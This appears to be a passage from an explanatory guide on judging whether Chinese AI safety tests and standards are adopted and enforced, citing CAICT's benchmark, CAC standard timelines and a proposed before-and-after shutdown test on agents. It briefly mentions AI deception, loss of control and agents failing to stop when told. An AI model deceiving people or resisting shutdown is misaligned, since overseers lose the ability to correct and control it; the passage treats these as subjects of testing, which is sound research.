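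A test may also appear in a plan long before anyone runs it. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. The researcher should wait for published scores before saying CAICT uses the test.

Standards can take longer than regulations. The CAC's generative AI standard was in preparation by February 2024, was published in March 2025 and took effect that November. The regulation on AI companions took effect seven months after its public draft, according to Concordia AI. A clause can also be too general to change what the law requires. The AI clause in China's revised Cybersecurity Law, for example, imposed no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

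Enforcement is the hardest result to see, because regulators seldom publish the details of failed tests. For the shutdown test, the researcher can get some evidence independently by running it on ten popular Chinese agents now and on their successors after the mandatory standard takes effect, probably in 2028. If the successors stop more reliably, the standard might be responsible, though developers could also have fixed the problem because customers complained. Testing foreign agents that aren't sold in China would help, since an equal improvement in those agents would suggest that the standard made little difference.
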